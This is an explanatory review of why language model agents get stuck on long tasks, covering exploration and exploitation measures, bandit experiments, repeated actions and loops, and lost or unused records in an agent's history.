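# Why language model agents get stuck and whether they explore too little

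## What it means for an agent to be stuck or to explore too little

A language model agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and sees the result before choosing the next. Such agents repair software, operate websites, run simulated experiments and steer robots through buildings. On long tasks, they sometimes stop making progress but keep acting. They repeat an action that has already failed, commit to one plan before testing another, or keep acting on a belief that the evidence has contradicted. A common explanation is that they explore too little. But researchers measure this in at least four ways, and an agent that finds information and then loses or ignores it can behave the same way as one that never looked for it.

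### The agent's cycle

Each turn begins with an observation, such as the contents of a file or the description of a room. The model reads it, usually writes out some reasoning, and then writes an action. The environment carries out the action and returns the next observation. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) write the history at step t as Hₜ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, …, oₜ), where each o is an observation and each a is an action. The agent's policy maps that history and the goal to the next action. A trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions in one run, and an episode is one attempt at a task, from start to end or reset.

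The model only takes in text or images and produces text. The software around it, called the harness, passes it observations, carries out its actions and controls what history it receives. Usage varies. For example, *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" only for the part that runs the environment and scores the result, and "scaffold" for the part that handles prompts and history.

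A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Long runs outgrow it, and the harness then has to drop some of the history. *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) capped the history at 200 messages and discarded the oldest. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used compaction, which replaces older history with a summary, whenever the history passed 4,096 tokens (word fragments). The same model on the same task can therefore have quite different records of its earlier steps, depending on the harness.

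Most tasks also hide part of their state. In an invented example used throughout, an agent must find a key in a house with a kitchen, a hall, a bedroom and a study. It sees only the room it is in, and closed drawers hide their contents. Once it leaves the bedroom, it can act only on a belief about the bedroom, meaning an estimate of a state it cannot currently see. This kind of problem is formally called a partially observable Markov decision process. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Seeing Isn't Believing* that many language model agents do not store this estimate anywhere. The model has to infer it again from the history at every step, so the belief depends on what the harness kept and how the model reads it.

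That inference can fail even in a simple maze. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.1 Thinking was shown only part of the maze, it backtracked needlessly and moved toward known dead ends. Its written reasoning focused on the current position and seldom mentioned past moves.

### Reinforcement learning, exploration and exploitation

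Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which an agent learns from rewards. The environment has states, each action moves the agent from one state to another, and some moves earn a reward. The agent adjusts its policy to raise the return, which is the total reward over an episode. A conventional reinforcement learning agent does this by changing the numbers inside its network over many episodes. A language model agent in use normally has fixed numbers, and anything it learns during a run has to live in its history. (The two categories overlap, since developers also train language models with reinforcement learning before anyone uses them as agents.)

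Exploration is acting to learn something about the environment that may be useful later, such as opening the study door to see what is inside. Exploitation is choosing the action that looks best given what the agent already knows, such as walking to the shelf where it last saw the key. Both use up the agent's limited steps, and you can't tell from a low score which of them went wrong.

*Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (Grams, Betz and colleagues, 2025) separates failures to explore from failures to use what has been found. It calculates the return a perfect planner could have earned using only the information in the agent's history. The exploration gap is the difference between the best possible return and the planner's return, and it measures how much return is lost to missing information. The exploitation gap is the difference between the planner's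 return and the agent's actual return. In the paper's worked example, the best possible return is 15. In one episode the agent knows enough to earn 9 and earns 9, so the whole shortfall of 6 comes from missing information. In the next it spends its steps on an unfamiliar path and earns only 3, but its history would now let the planner earn 12. Someone looking only at the reward would conclude that the agent had got worse, even though its exploration gap had halved from 6 to 3.

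### Three searches for one key

Suppose the agent tries to open a kitchen drawer and reads that it is locked. It tries twice more and reads the same message each time.

In another run, the agent never repeats an action. It opens the kitchen cupboards one by one, then the oven, the jars and the bread bin, and every action returns something new. But the key is in the study, and the agent never leaves the kitchen. This is premature commitment, which means settling on a strategy or explanation before testing the alternatives.

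In a last run, the agent passes through the bedroom early on, and the observation includes a key on the shelf. Twenty steps later, the agent describes the bedroom as empty in its reasoning and goes to search the study. It now holds a stale belief, one that the evidence has already contradicted.

Suppose the harness replaces one action in ten with a random one, and the kitchen offers twenty possible actions. Nineteen of the twenty are something other than pulling the locked drawer, so the repetition breaks after about ten steps. But an agent with no usable record of the locked drawer may go straight back to it.

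The same amount of randomness does little to help the agent that searches only the kitchen. Only one of the twenty actions leads out of the door, so chance takes the agent into the hall about once in 200 steps, and its own next choice may take it back. Choosing rooms at random would help far more than choosing single actions at random. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in a game with a hidden tree of rewards, where some branches give high rewards early and then level off. With 36 queries, GPT-5 outside its reasoning mode reached 58% of the maximum reward. A few lines of code reached 94% by picking the next node at random from all the open branches, with a preference for promising ones.

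The agent with the stale belief gains almost nothing from exploring more, because it has already made the observation it needs. A random walk might reach the bedroom shelf by luck, but it also adds text to the history, so the harness cuts the line about the key sooner. Reminding the agent of what it saw would help more than any number of extra actions.

### Four ways to measure too little exploration

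Coverage is the share of an environment's states, objects or facts that an agent has discovered. In May 2026, Ye and colleagues placed agents in three text-based worlds with no task, prompted them to explore for up to 100 steps, and checked their discoveries against a prepared list. Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5% of the items on average, GPT-4.1 found 49.3%, and the small open model Qwen3-4B found 28.5%.

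How much an agent has explored depends on what counts as a discovery. In *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide*, La Malfa, Alon and colleagues (2026) sent agents through simulated buildings to choose the safest room for an evacuation. With a program keeping its notes, Claude Sonnet 5.5 entered 74% of the rooms but got a clear view of only 57% of the objects. *Clearing the Fog* (2026) makes a similar distinction for online shopping, where a product is "exposed" once it appears in a list of results and "focused" only when the agent opens its page. An agent could therefore page through hundreds of products without inspecting any of them. More coverage is also not always better, since an agent searching a house for a key can stop if it finds the key in the first room.

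When an agent chooses repeatedly among the same few options, researchers can count suffix failures, which are runs in which the agent never chooses the best option again after an early point. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) describes agents that had to delegate work to one of two peers, 50 times in a row. Over 30 runs, the number of times they chose the better peer clustered near 0 and near 50. The agents picked a peer within the first few rounds and stayed with it, even when it was the worse one. Counting suffix failures misses the runs in which an agent settles on the better peer after two rounds, although that agent has explored just as little. The measure also requires a best option that the experimenter knows and the agent can choose repeatedly, so it does not apply to a search for a single key.

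Repetition is easier to detect, because it only requires the log of a run. A loop is a repeated action that returns an observation the agent already has, as with the locked drawer. An agent can explore poorly without looping, as in the kitchen search, so a low loop count doesn't show that it explored well. Some repetition is also sensible. A drawer may have been unlocked since the last attempt, and an agent going from the bedroom to the study has to pass through the hall even if it has been there before. *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by not penalizing an agent's first two crossings of each passage, because even an efficient search of an unknown maze can require two. The count restarts whenever the agent makes progress.

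An agent can also cover much of its environment and still repeat itself often. *MNIST-PRO* (2026) has agents move across a hidden image and uncover it piece by piece. GPT-5.6 Terra reached 81.3% coverage on the first level when the harness supplied a grid map. On the second level, with the same kind of map, it made 61.4 moves, 46.1% of which were revisits.

Action efficiency compares the number of actions an agent needs to solve a task with a human baseline. A person would try the locked drawer once, glance round the kitchen and move on, so the comparison captures every kind of waste. But it doesn't distinguish between the locked drawer, the kitchen search and the forgotten shelf, because all three show up as extra actions. Part of any gap also reflects people's prior knowledge of where keys are usually kept. A low count can also mean that the agent gave up. In September 2025, Luo and colleagues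 had DeepSeek-V3 work out the rules of heredity in a simulated genetics laboratory. When they let the model stop at any time, its tool calls fell from about 71 to about 12, and its poor score barely changed. Measured by actions alone, the shorter runs would look about six times as efficient.

### Three rival explanations

All four measures describe behavior without identifying its cause. The agent without a key may have gathered too little information because it never entered the bedroom. It may have seen the key but lost the record when its context was compacted. Or it may still have the record in its context window but fail to use it when choosing its next action. Encouraging the agent to explore addresses only the first cause.

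In April 2026, Park and colleagues ran 13 models on grid maps with hidden tasks. A model's rate of exploration errors accounted for almost all the variation in success (R² = 0.947), while its rate of exploitation errors accounted for almost none (0.006). This is weaker evidence of too little exploration than it appears. The maps make the result likely, since no agent can complete a task it has not found. More importantly, a move counts as an exploration error if the agent has no known task ready to complete and the move either brings it no closer to unseen ground or retraces its path too often. An agent that has lost track of its own map makes the same moves. Both kinds of error fell when the harness gave the agent a running list of visited cells, unvisited cells and discovered tasks, so some of the recorded exploration errors probably occurred because agents lost track of what they had already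 seen.

In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested agents in text-game houses much like the invented one, with rooms, keys and locked boxes. Agents first carried out tasks and then took a quiz about the house. If a run could not have revealed a fact, such as whether a box was locked when the agent never tried the lid, the correct answer was "unanswerable". GPT-5.1 answered 62.5% of questions about location correctly but only 35.9% of those about hidden properties such as whether a box was locked. Liu and colleagues conclude that weak exploration is a bigger obstacle than weak recall. But an agent that had not looked could still answer correctly by saying "unanswerable", so a low score may partly reflect guessing.

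La Malfa and colleagues separate the causes more directly by running the same models twice, once with a program that stores the agent's map and once with only the model's own history. They question the agent about the map periodically to see whether it ever recorded an object and whether it later lost it. In August 2026, the open-weight models, whose internals anyone can download, saw only 39% of the objects even with the stored map, so they lacked information. Without the stored map, the share of seen objects that reached their final map fell from 56% to 29%. Of that 27-point drop, 15 points came from objects the agents never recorded and 12 from objects they recorded and then lost.

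Stronger models failed in other ways. Gemini 4 Argon entered nearly every room and kept 97% of what it recorded, but about 40% of the checkable claims it gave to justify its final choice did not match what it had seen. Gemini ran at low reasoning effort, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol ran with reasoning off, so all three may do better in normal use.

Deleting a record is a cleaner test of forgetting. Chen and colleagues took 300 histories from Qwen3-8B, each ending just before the model's next action, and removed the latest action and its result from one copy of each. The model repeated that action in 48.8% of samples without the record, compared with 3.3% with it. Forgetting therefore causes repetition, but it is not the only cause. In 25.2% of full runs under compaction, the same model repeated an action whose record was still in its context word for word.

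Engländer and colleagues did the most to isolate unused information, by planting the complete solution in the agent's environment. In 97.5% of runs on AppWorld, a set of everyday digital tasks, gpt-oss-120b read documentation for a command that returns the solution, but it called the command in only 0.5%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, three models came across the planted solution in 79–81% of runs and opened or ran it in 37–50%. On software repair tasks, agents with only a command line used the solutions they found about twice as often as agents that also had a file editor. An agent might deliberately leave a solution unused because using it looks like cheating, but that concern should not depend on whether the agent has an editor.

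## Choosing among options of unknown value

Much of the research on exploration uses the multi-armed bandit, a far smaller problem than the search for a key. The whole history fits into a short prompt, so lost records are unlikely to explain a failure. The remaining explanations are that the agent gathered too little information or used it poorly.

In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, an agent chooses one of K options in each of T rounds. Each option gives a random reward whose average the agent doesn't know. In the simplest version the reward is 1 or 0, so an option's average reward, μ, is its probability of giving a 1. The agent sees only the reward of the option it chose. In most versions the averages never change, and the agent's choices don't affect which options it has later.

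Researchers usually score the agent by its regret, which is the reward it should expect to lose by not choosing the best option every time:

R_T = Σₜ (μ* − μ(aₜ))

μ* is the average reward of the best option, and μ(aₜ) is the average reward of the option the agent chose in round t. If the best option gives a reward 60% of the time and another does so 50% of the time, each choice of the worse option adds 0.1 to the regret. Every agent accumulates some regret, because it has to try the worse options to find out that they are worse. A good agent's total soon grows very slowly, while an agent stuck on a worse option adds the same amount every round.

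### How one unlucky draw can decide a run

The greedy rule tries each option once and then always chooses the one with the highest average reward so far. Suppose option A gives a reward of 1 60% of the time, option B does so 50% of the time, and both otherwise give 0. In 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of runs, A gives 0 on its first try and B gives 1, so the greedy rule chooses B. B's average will drift down toward 0.5, but it can never reach 0 because of that first success. The agent therefore never tries A again, which is a suffix failure, and A's average stays at 0. The regret is 4.9 over 50 rounds and 49.9 over 500.

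The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, avoids this by adding a bonus for uncertainty to each option's average:

scoreᵢ = x̄ᵢ + c √(ln t / nᵢ)

In this formula x̄ᵢ is the average reward from option i so far, nᵢ is the number of times the agent has chosen it, t is the current round, and c sets the size of the bonus. After trying each option once, the agent always chooses the highest score. The bonus shrinks each time the agent chooses an option and slowly grows while the agent leaves it alone. Take the same unlucky start with c = 1, and let B fail, succeed and fail on its next three tries:

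| Round | B's record so far | A's score | B's score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 of 1 | 0 + 1.05 = 1.05 | 1 + 1.05 = 2.05 | B |
| 4 | 1 of 2 | 0 + 1.18 = 1.18 | 0.50 + 0.83 = 1.33 | B |
| 5 | 2 of 3 | 0 + 1.27 = 1.27 | 0.67 + 0.73 = 1.40 | B |
| 6 | 2 of 4 | 0 + 1.34 = 1.34 | 0.50 + 0.67 = 1.17 | A |

UCB goes back to A in round 6. Even if B had paid every single time, it would have gone back in round 11.

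The difference also appears in theory. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* constructs a bandit problem on which the greedy rule's expected regret grows in proportion to T, the number of rounds. For an algorithm related to UCB, the paper proves that expected regret grows no faster than √T log T. Multiplying the number of rounds by 100 multiplies the greedy rule's regret by about 100, but raises the upper bound for the other algorithm by a factor of only somewhat more than 10.

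### GPT-4 and the one prompt that worked

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models explore in a bandit problem without special training. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The main problem usually lasted 100 rounds and had five options, one that gave a reward 60% of the time and four that did so 40% of the time.

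The prompt varied in five ways, which gives 32 designs. The options were either buttons or advertisements. Some prompts hinted at the need to balance exploration and exploitation. Some listed every past round, while others summarized how often each option had been chosen and its average reward. The model had to name one option or give a probability for each, and it either reasoned in writing first or answered directly. The temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of the next word is, also varied. GPT-4 was expensive to run, so it was tested on only ten of the possible combinations, with ten runs each.

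With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 had a suffix failure in 5 of 10 runs, meaning that it never chose the best option in the second half of the run. The greedy rule failed this way 48% of the time and UCB 2%. In a longer test of 500 rounds, more than 60% of GPT-4's 20 runs ended in suffix failure. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse than GPT-4.

At 100 rounds, reward alone would not have revealed the problem. On a scale where 0 means always choosing a bad option and 1 means always choosing the best, GPT-4's median reward was 0.63, compared with 0.55 for UCB. In some runs, GPT-4 settled on the best option early by luck and collected more reward than UCB, which was still checking the others. The reward lost in the unlucky runs became clear only in the longer test.

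Krishnamurthy and colleagues also counted how often GPT-4 chose the option with the highest average so far, as the greedy rule always does. When the prompt summarized the history but gave no other help, GPT-4 chose that option in 99% of rounds, and 6 of 10 runs ended in suffix failure. With the plainest prompt, it chose that option in only 52% of rounds, yet about as many runs failed. "Too greedy" therefore describes GPT-4 well with the summary but not with the plainest prompt, where it often stayed with an option that did not have the best record.

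GPT-4 explored adequately with one combination: the buttons, the hint, the summary, written reasoning with an extra reminder to reason, and a temperature of 0. Over 40 runs of 200 rounds, it had suffix failures in 3% of runs. Replacing the summary with the raw list of rounds raised the figure to 12%, so part of the success came from arithmetic that the harness had done for the model. Two other prompts, which required GPT-4 to give a probability for each option, also prevented suffix failures, but GPT-4 kept spreading its choices almost evenly until the end.

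### Working out the right choice and making another

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of under-exploration. They tested Google's open Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on bandits of 50 rounds. With ten options to choose from, the smallest model tried 40% of them on average and the two larger ones tried 65%. The models tried almost all of these in the first ten rounds. Without written reasoning, models of every size tried only about 25% of the options, which is less exploration than the greedy rule, since that rule tries every option once.

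In another test, the researchers wrote the history themselves. They filled it with random choices, repeated the last one up to 100 times, and recorded the model's next choice. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, even when that action had earned poor rewards. Schmied and colleagues call this frequency bias. An agent with this bias can look as though it is exploiting a good option when it is only copying its own history. The 27-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent action only 14% of the time, but it strongly favored whichever option had earned the best rewards so far.

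Schmied and colleagues then asked the 27-billion-parameter model to write out the UCB rule, calculate the scores and act on them. In 87% of its answers, the calculation pointed to the correct option. Even then, the model chose that option only 21% of the time, while 58% of the time it chose the highest-scoring option among those it had already tried (the paper's introduction gives 64%). They call this a gap between knowing and doing.

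The gap is narrower than its name suggests. If the model had already tried the best-scoring option overall, that option would also be the best-scoring one among those tried. So most of the errors came when the model's own calculation gave the highest score to an option it had not tried. This fits with another of the paper's results, that the 27-billion-parameter model came close to UCB when the software tried every option once at the start.

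A smaller experiment in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* suggests that the difficulty lies in the calculation instead. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, repeatedly chose between two peers, one right 60% of the time and the other 40%. With an ordinary prompt, 50% of runs ended with the model choosing the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds. Putting the UCB formula in the prompt cut this to 23.3%, and giving the model scores from an external calculator cut it to zero, so Qwen could act on the right numbers once it had them. But with only two peers, there is soon no untried option left, so the experiment hardly tests the step at which Gemma failed.

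### Random and directed exploration in people and models

An agent can explore in two quite different ways. Random exploration means choosing unpredictably, so that the agent sometimes lands on an option that looks poor. Directed exploration means choosing an option because the agent knows little about it, which is what UCB's bonus achieves. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, measured both by fitting one equation to the choices of people and models:

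P(k) ∝ exp(β[Qₖ + φSₖ + ρIₖ])

P(k) is the chance of choosing option k, Qₖ is its estimated value, and Sₖ is the uncertainty of that estimate. Iₖ is 1 if k was the previous choice and 0 otherwise. A lower β makes choices more random. A positive φ makes the agent favor uncertain options, and a negative φ makes it avoid them. ρ measures the agent's tendency to repeat its previous choice.

The human data came from two earlier experiments. In one, 45 people played ten-round games with two options whose average rewards stayed fixed. In the other, 31 people played 300 rounds with four options whose average rewards drifted, so an option that had given low rewards could later become the best. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 played the same games, as did three models built to reason at length: o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. Each prompt contained all past choices and rewards.

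In the fixed game, the basic models chose more randomly than people and showed less directed exploration. With reasoning, the models behaved more like people. Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the human level of directed exploration, and o3-mini at its high reasoning setting exceeded it.

This did not carry over to the drifting game. Reasoning made most models more sensitive to uncertainty, but they still showed almost no directed exploration. The basic versions of Gemini and DeepSeek still avoided uncertain options. The models and UCB tended to commit heavily by about round 50, as if the averages were fixed, and adjusted only after much more evidence. People exploited at a steadier rate and had the lowest regret. Reasoning still brought the regret of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 close to the human level and below that of the standard algorithms, so a model can score almost as well as people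 without exploring as they do.

Not all the models explored too little. In a second analysis, Zhang and colleagues estimated how quickly each model reduced its exploration as it gained experience. Most of the basic models reduced it too slowly, and GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly reduced it at all. But o3-mini stopped exploring too early. It may have checked the uncertain option at the start and then settled on one, which would explain why it showed more directed exploration than people but still explored too little overall.

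Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, used a game that separates gathering evidence from using it. One of four buttons lights up red 90% of the time, and the others 50% of the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons randomly unavailable, and then names the biased one. Presses earn nothing, so only the final answer counts. A perfect player wins 67.8% of games. The 46 people who completed the experiment won about 61%, and the best model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well.

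Guiomar and colleagues then calculated how much of each player's shortfall came from poor button choices and how much from a poor final answer. Across eight models, extended reasoning cut the loss from poor answers by 10.9 percentage points but the loss from poor button choices by only 3.0. Several reasoning models used their evidence at least as well as people did, but every model lost more than people did through its button choices.

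But this was often too much exploration rather than too little. The best strategy in this game is to press whichever button currently looks most likely to be biased. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of the evidence. After 15 rounds, the button it named had a 52% probability of being the biased one, given what it had seen. With extended reasoning, that probability rose to 80%.

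### Locking onto one option

Some newer models still settle on one option when they answer without reasoning. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek chose between planets X and Y for 100 rounds, answering with a single letter. When each planet gave a reward 25% of the time, people in an earlier study had split their visits about evenly. At a temperature of 0, DeepSeek made at least 80% of its visits to one planet in 97% of runs, Gemini did so in 95% and GPT-4.1 in 90%.

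Sticking with one planet did not reduce the models' reward here, since both planets were equally rewarding. In a second test, X gave a reward 75% of the time and Y 25%, and at the same temperature all three models chose X in at least 95% of rounds. But the models almost always started with X, so sticking with one planet kept them on the better one. The researchers did not test the reverse case, with Y as the better planet, where the same habit could have reduced the models' reward.

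In the delegation study in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (July 2026), Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 chose between two peers that were right 60% and 50% of the time. Some of the 50-round runs settled on the better peer and others on the worse one. The prompt listed each peer's number of attempts and success rate, and included a hint that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored. Similar summaries and hints had helped GPT-4 in 2024.

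Fifty rounds are too few to reliably tell these two peers apart. Even if an agent tried each of them 25 times, the worse peer would have the better record about one time in five, so ending up with the worse peer is weak evidence of poor exploration. Stronger evidence is that the models settled on one peer within the first few rounds, while UCB kept checking both and mostly leaned toward the better one. The clearest failure came when one peer was right only 10% of the time and the other 50%, and Qwen still often gave the weaker peer nearly all the work. GPT-5 explored more than the other two models, but it also often settled on one peer.

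The same paper describes a harder test with ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B. Each copy held one passage, and only two of the ten passages helped to answer the question. The researchers reassigned the passages at random for every question, so no copy was consistently the best one to consult. The copies often kept consulting the same peer, although their prompts told them to balance exploration and exploitation. They did worse than copies that chose a peer at random.

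### How far the results carry over to long tasks

Bandits are difficult because their rewards are noisy. The agent learns little from one try, so it has to retry options that failed. In the house with the hidden key, one look inside a drawer is usually enough to know whether the key is there, and an agent that pulls a locked drawer again is looping. An agent that never returns to a failed option would do badly in a noisy bandit but perhaps quite well in the house.

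Laboratory work is closer to a bandit problem, since measurements vary and every experiment costs money. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five language models a fixed budget of simulated measurements to find the best candidate. Three spent most of the budget retesting the same candidates. On an artificial set of candidates, another model made the opposite mistake of trusting single measurements, and all five ended with a worse choice than a simple scripted strategy. Giving the models a list of untried candidates reduced the retesting, and on real protein data it helped two of them choose much better. Those two had apparently run short of new candidates to propose, which cannot happen when the prompt names every option.

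Long tasks also differ from bandits in that each action changes what the agent can do next. In *Exploration with Foundation Models*, Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5 on bandits and then on a grid of 25 squares. On bandits with two options, GPT-4 kept up with the standard algorithms when the chances of reward differed by at least 40 percentage points, and fell behind when they differed by 20. On the grid, the models went almost straight to a reward when they knew its location. When the reward was hidden, they kept returning to squares they had already visited. Telling them to consult their record of visited squares helped but did not solve the problem. Success on an easy bandit is therefore weak evidence that a model can keep track of where it has been.

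The summary that helped GPT-4 in 2024 is also harder to produce in a long task. Counts and averages work when the agent repeatedly chooses among the same few options, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that they summarize very little when the agent meets each situation only once or twice. When options resemble one another, trying one also gives the agent information about similar ones. JafariRaviz and colleagues had models search for the highest point of a hidden function, and Qwen2.5-7B often spent most of its remaining queries around the first peak it found.

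However, prior knowledge can save an agent much of the exploring. A person looking for a key would try the hook by the door before the oven. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) tested how models use such knowledge by giving the three options in a bandit meaningful names. In one version, the agent chose among fields called "Productive Grassland", "Rocky Hills" and "Arid Desert". They measured regret from 0 (always choosing the best option) to 1 (always choosing the worst). UCB, which ignores names, scored 0.15.

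When the grassland gave the highest reward, the open model OLMo 3.1 32B scored 0.01, far better than UCB. Its score worsened to 0.97 when the labels were swapped so that the desert gave the highest reward. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite matched UCB in both cases, and also when the labels were random strings of letters and digits. But when it recommended clothes to users, its score worsened from 0.07 with helpful names to 0.56 with misleading ones. Each condition had only ten runs, but the rewards had no noise, so trying each option once would have revealed the best one.

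The models also switched options much more readily after a negative reward than after a positive one, although only the differences between rewards matter. Warning them about misleading names and telling them to explore made them try more options. This usually lowered regret when the names were misleading, but usually raised it when they were helpful, because the models then spent rounds checking the desert.

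## Repeated actions and loops

Retrying makes sense in a noisy bandit, but when a tool gives the same output every time, it only uses up a step. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues proposed a definition of this waste that a program can check, along with a training method, DeLoop, to reduce it. Each step t gets a signature made of the action and the observation that followed:

xₜ = (κ(aₜ), oₜ)

Here κ standardizes the formatting of a tool call, so that two calls that differ only by an extra space count as the same. Step t is a looping action if xₜ = xᵢ for some earlier step i. A run loops if it contains at least one looping action, and the loop rate is the share of runs that loop.

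In one run, Qwen3-8B had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. One tool finds the next unvisited server, and another marks a server as visited. The agent searched from row 3, column 0, and the tool returned the server at that position. After some other work, the agent ran the same search twice more and got the same answer, because it had never marked the server as visited. The last two searches count as looping actions only because they returned the same server as before.

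The definition is a little too strict, because it also counts a sensible check for a change that hasn't happened.

Other researchers count repetition differently. *TIDE* (2026), a framework for diagnosing agents, looks for cycles, in which one or more actions leave the environment as it was before them. It counts a cycle as a loop only when the agent immediately repeats it, so it would count only the last of the three searches. In the *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, government AI institutes looked for the same call on at least three consecutive turns. By that rule, the agent on the grid did not repeat itself. The rates from these three sources are therefore not comparable.

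### How often agents loop

Chen and colleagues ran most of their tests on CodeGym, a set of coding problems that an agent solves through tool calls. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs when it had its full history in context. The loop rate rose to 57.3% when the harness summarized any history longer than 4,096 tokens, and to 64.7% when the limit was 2,048 tokens. At the 4,096-token limit, runs with a loop contained 6.5 looping actions on average and took 10.5 more actions than runs without one.

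Stronger models also looped. Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 21.3% of runs with its full history and in 34.3% with summaries. Its harness began summarizing at only 1,400 tokens because the Gemini models finished their tasks in fewer steps and would seldom have reached a higher limit. With summaries, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of the runs in which it looped and 12% of the others. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 85% and 68%.

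In February 2026, *TIDE* reported the loop ratio, the share of an agent's actions that repeat a cycle, for 17 models in five environments. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never exceeded 0.2%. At the other extreme, the small model Mistral-7B reached 63.3% on FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into a hole.

The paper concludes that larger models in the same family consistently loop less, but its results include exceptions. On FrozenLake, the loop ratio was 32.0% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 37.7% for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. Reasoning did not reliably reduce looping either. In a simulated online shop, the loop ratio was 2.6% for Phi-4 and 35.7% for its reasoning version.

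The joint exercise, published in January 2026, tested two unnamed open models on cybersecurity puzzles. Model E made the same call on three or more consecutive turns in 28.9% of runs, and Model F did so in 12.4%. Yet Model E was more successful, solving the easier set of puzzles in about 68% of attempts, compared with about 57% for Model F. Model F usually gave up early when it was failing, which left it fewer chances to repeat itself. Model E kept going until its token budget ran out in about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder puzzles, and doubling the budget barely improved its results.

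Some of the repetition may have come from the test environment. In one run, the agent called the give-up tool two turns in a row, explaining each time that the system was not responding to its calls.

### Repetition in text and in reasoning

Language models repeated themselves long before anyone used them as agents. In 2022, Xu and colleagues described how this repetition reinforces itself. The more often a model repeats a passage, the more confidently it predicts the same passage again, which makes the loop hard to break. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), Pipis, Garg and colleagues found the same growing confidence in newer models that reason at length before they answer.

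Pipis and colleagues gave open models problems from a high-school mathematics contest. At a temperature of 0, where a model always picks the most likely next word, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses and one with 32 billion looped in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, compared with 4% for the larger model whose reasoning it had learned to imitate. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped far more on the hardest problems (51%) than on the easiest (13%). The researchers conclude that models loop largely because they have learned their training examples imperfectly.

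They demonstrated how this could happen with a small network and an artificial puzzle. A path leads from a start to a junction with five branches, and one branch leads to the goal. At every point, the training examples move toward the goal 70% of the time and return to the start 30% of the time. Returning is easy to learn. If the network cannot tell which branch is right, it has to divide the 70% among all five:

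P(return) = p = 0.30  
P(each branch) = (1 − p)/n = 0.70/5 = 0.14

Returning to the start is now the most likely single action at the junction, even though the examples moved forward more than twice as often. At a temperature of 0, the trained network kept going back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.48% of tests, while picking a branch at random would have succeeded in 20%.

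A second version of the puzzle removed this difficulty. The training examples showed random choices among the branches and returns to the start only after a wrong end. The network was still slightly more likely to choose some branches than others, and this bias persisted from one visit to the next. It therefore kept re-entering the same one or two branches, and at a temperature of 0 it reached the goal in only 44% of tests. Adding some randomness raised this to about 99%, but in a version of the harder puzzle the network with added randomness still took 2.7 times as many steps as a perfect learner.

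In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens just before a model starts to loop. They built a set of 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as long divisions and logical paradoxes. On these problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got stuck repeating statements in 44.9% of its answers. No model without reasoning training did so in more than 2.9%, and Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning did so in 0.3%.

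These loops often began at an impasse, when the model had no solution but kept trying. It first repeated its ideas in different words, then repeated the words themselves. It also used words such as "But" and "Wait" more often and gave them more attention, which is the weight a model places on earlier words when choosing the next one. Duan and colleagues argue that this attention drives the loop. They compared 50 looping samples with 50 others and found that the shift in attention comes before the loop. This does not establish that it causes the loop, since an impasse could produce both.

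All of these loops occur in text the model itself generates, with no new observation to interrupt them, whereas an agent that repeats a tool call sees a result after each attempt. The closest parallel among agents is the frequency bias of the small Gemma model, which usually copied the action that appeared most often in its history.

### Lost and unused records

A single record of an action makes the agent less likely to repeat it. In the deletion test by Chen and colleagues, described earlier, the agent repeated the action in 3.3% of samples when the record was present and 48.8% when it was deleted. A long series of identical records might still have the self-reinforcing effect seen in Gemma.

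The wording of the record made little difference. At 150 points where the agent had looped, the model repeated the action in 15.3% of samples with the original record, 17.6% with a one-line note and 43.3% with no record. The age of the record mattered more. In a similar test, the model repeated an action in 4.9% of samples right after taking it, but in 16.5% once more history had built up.

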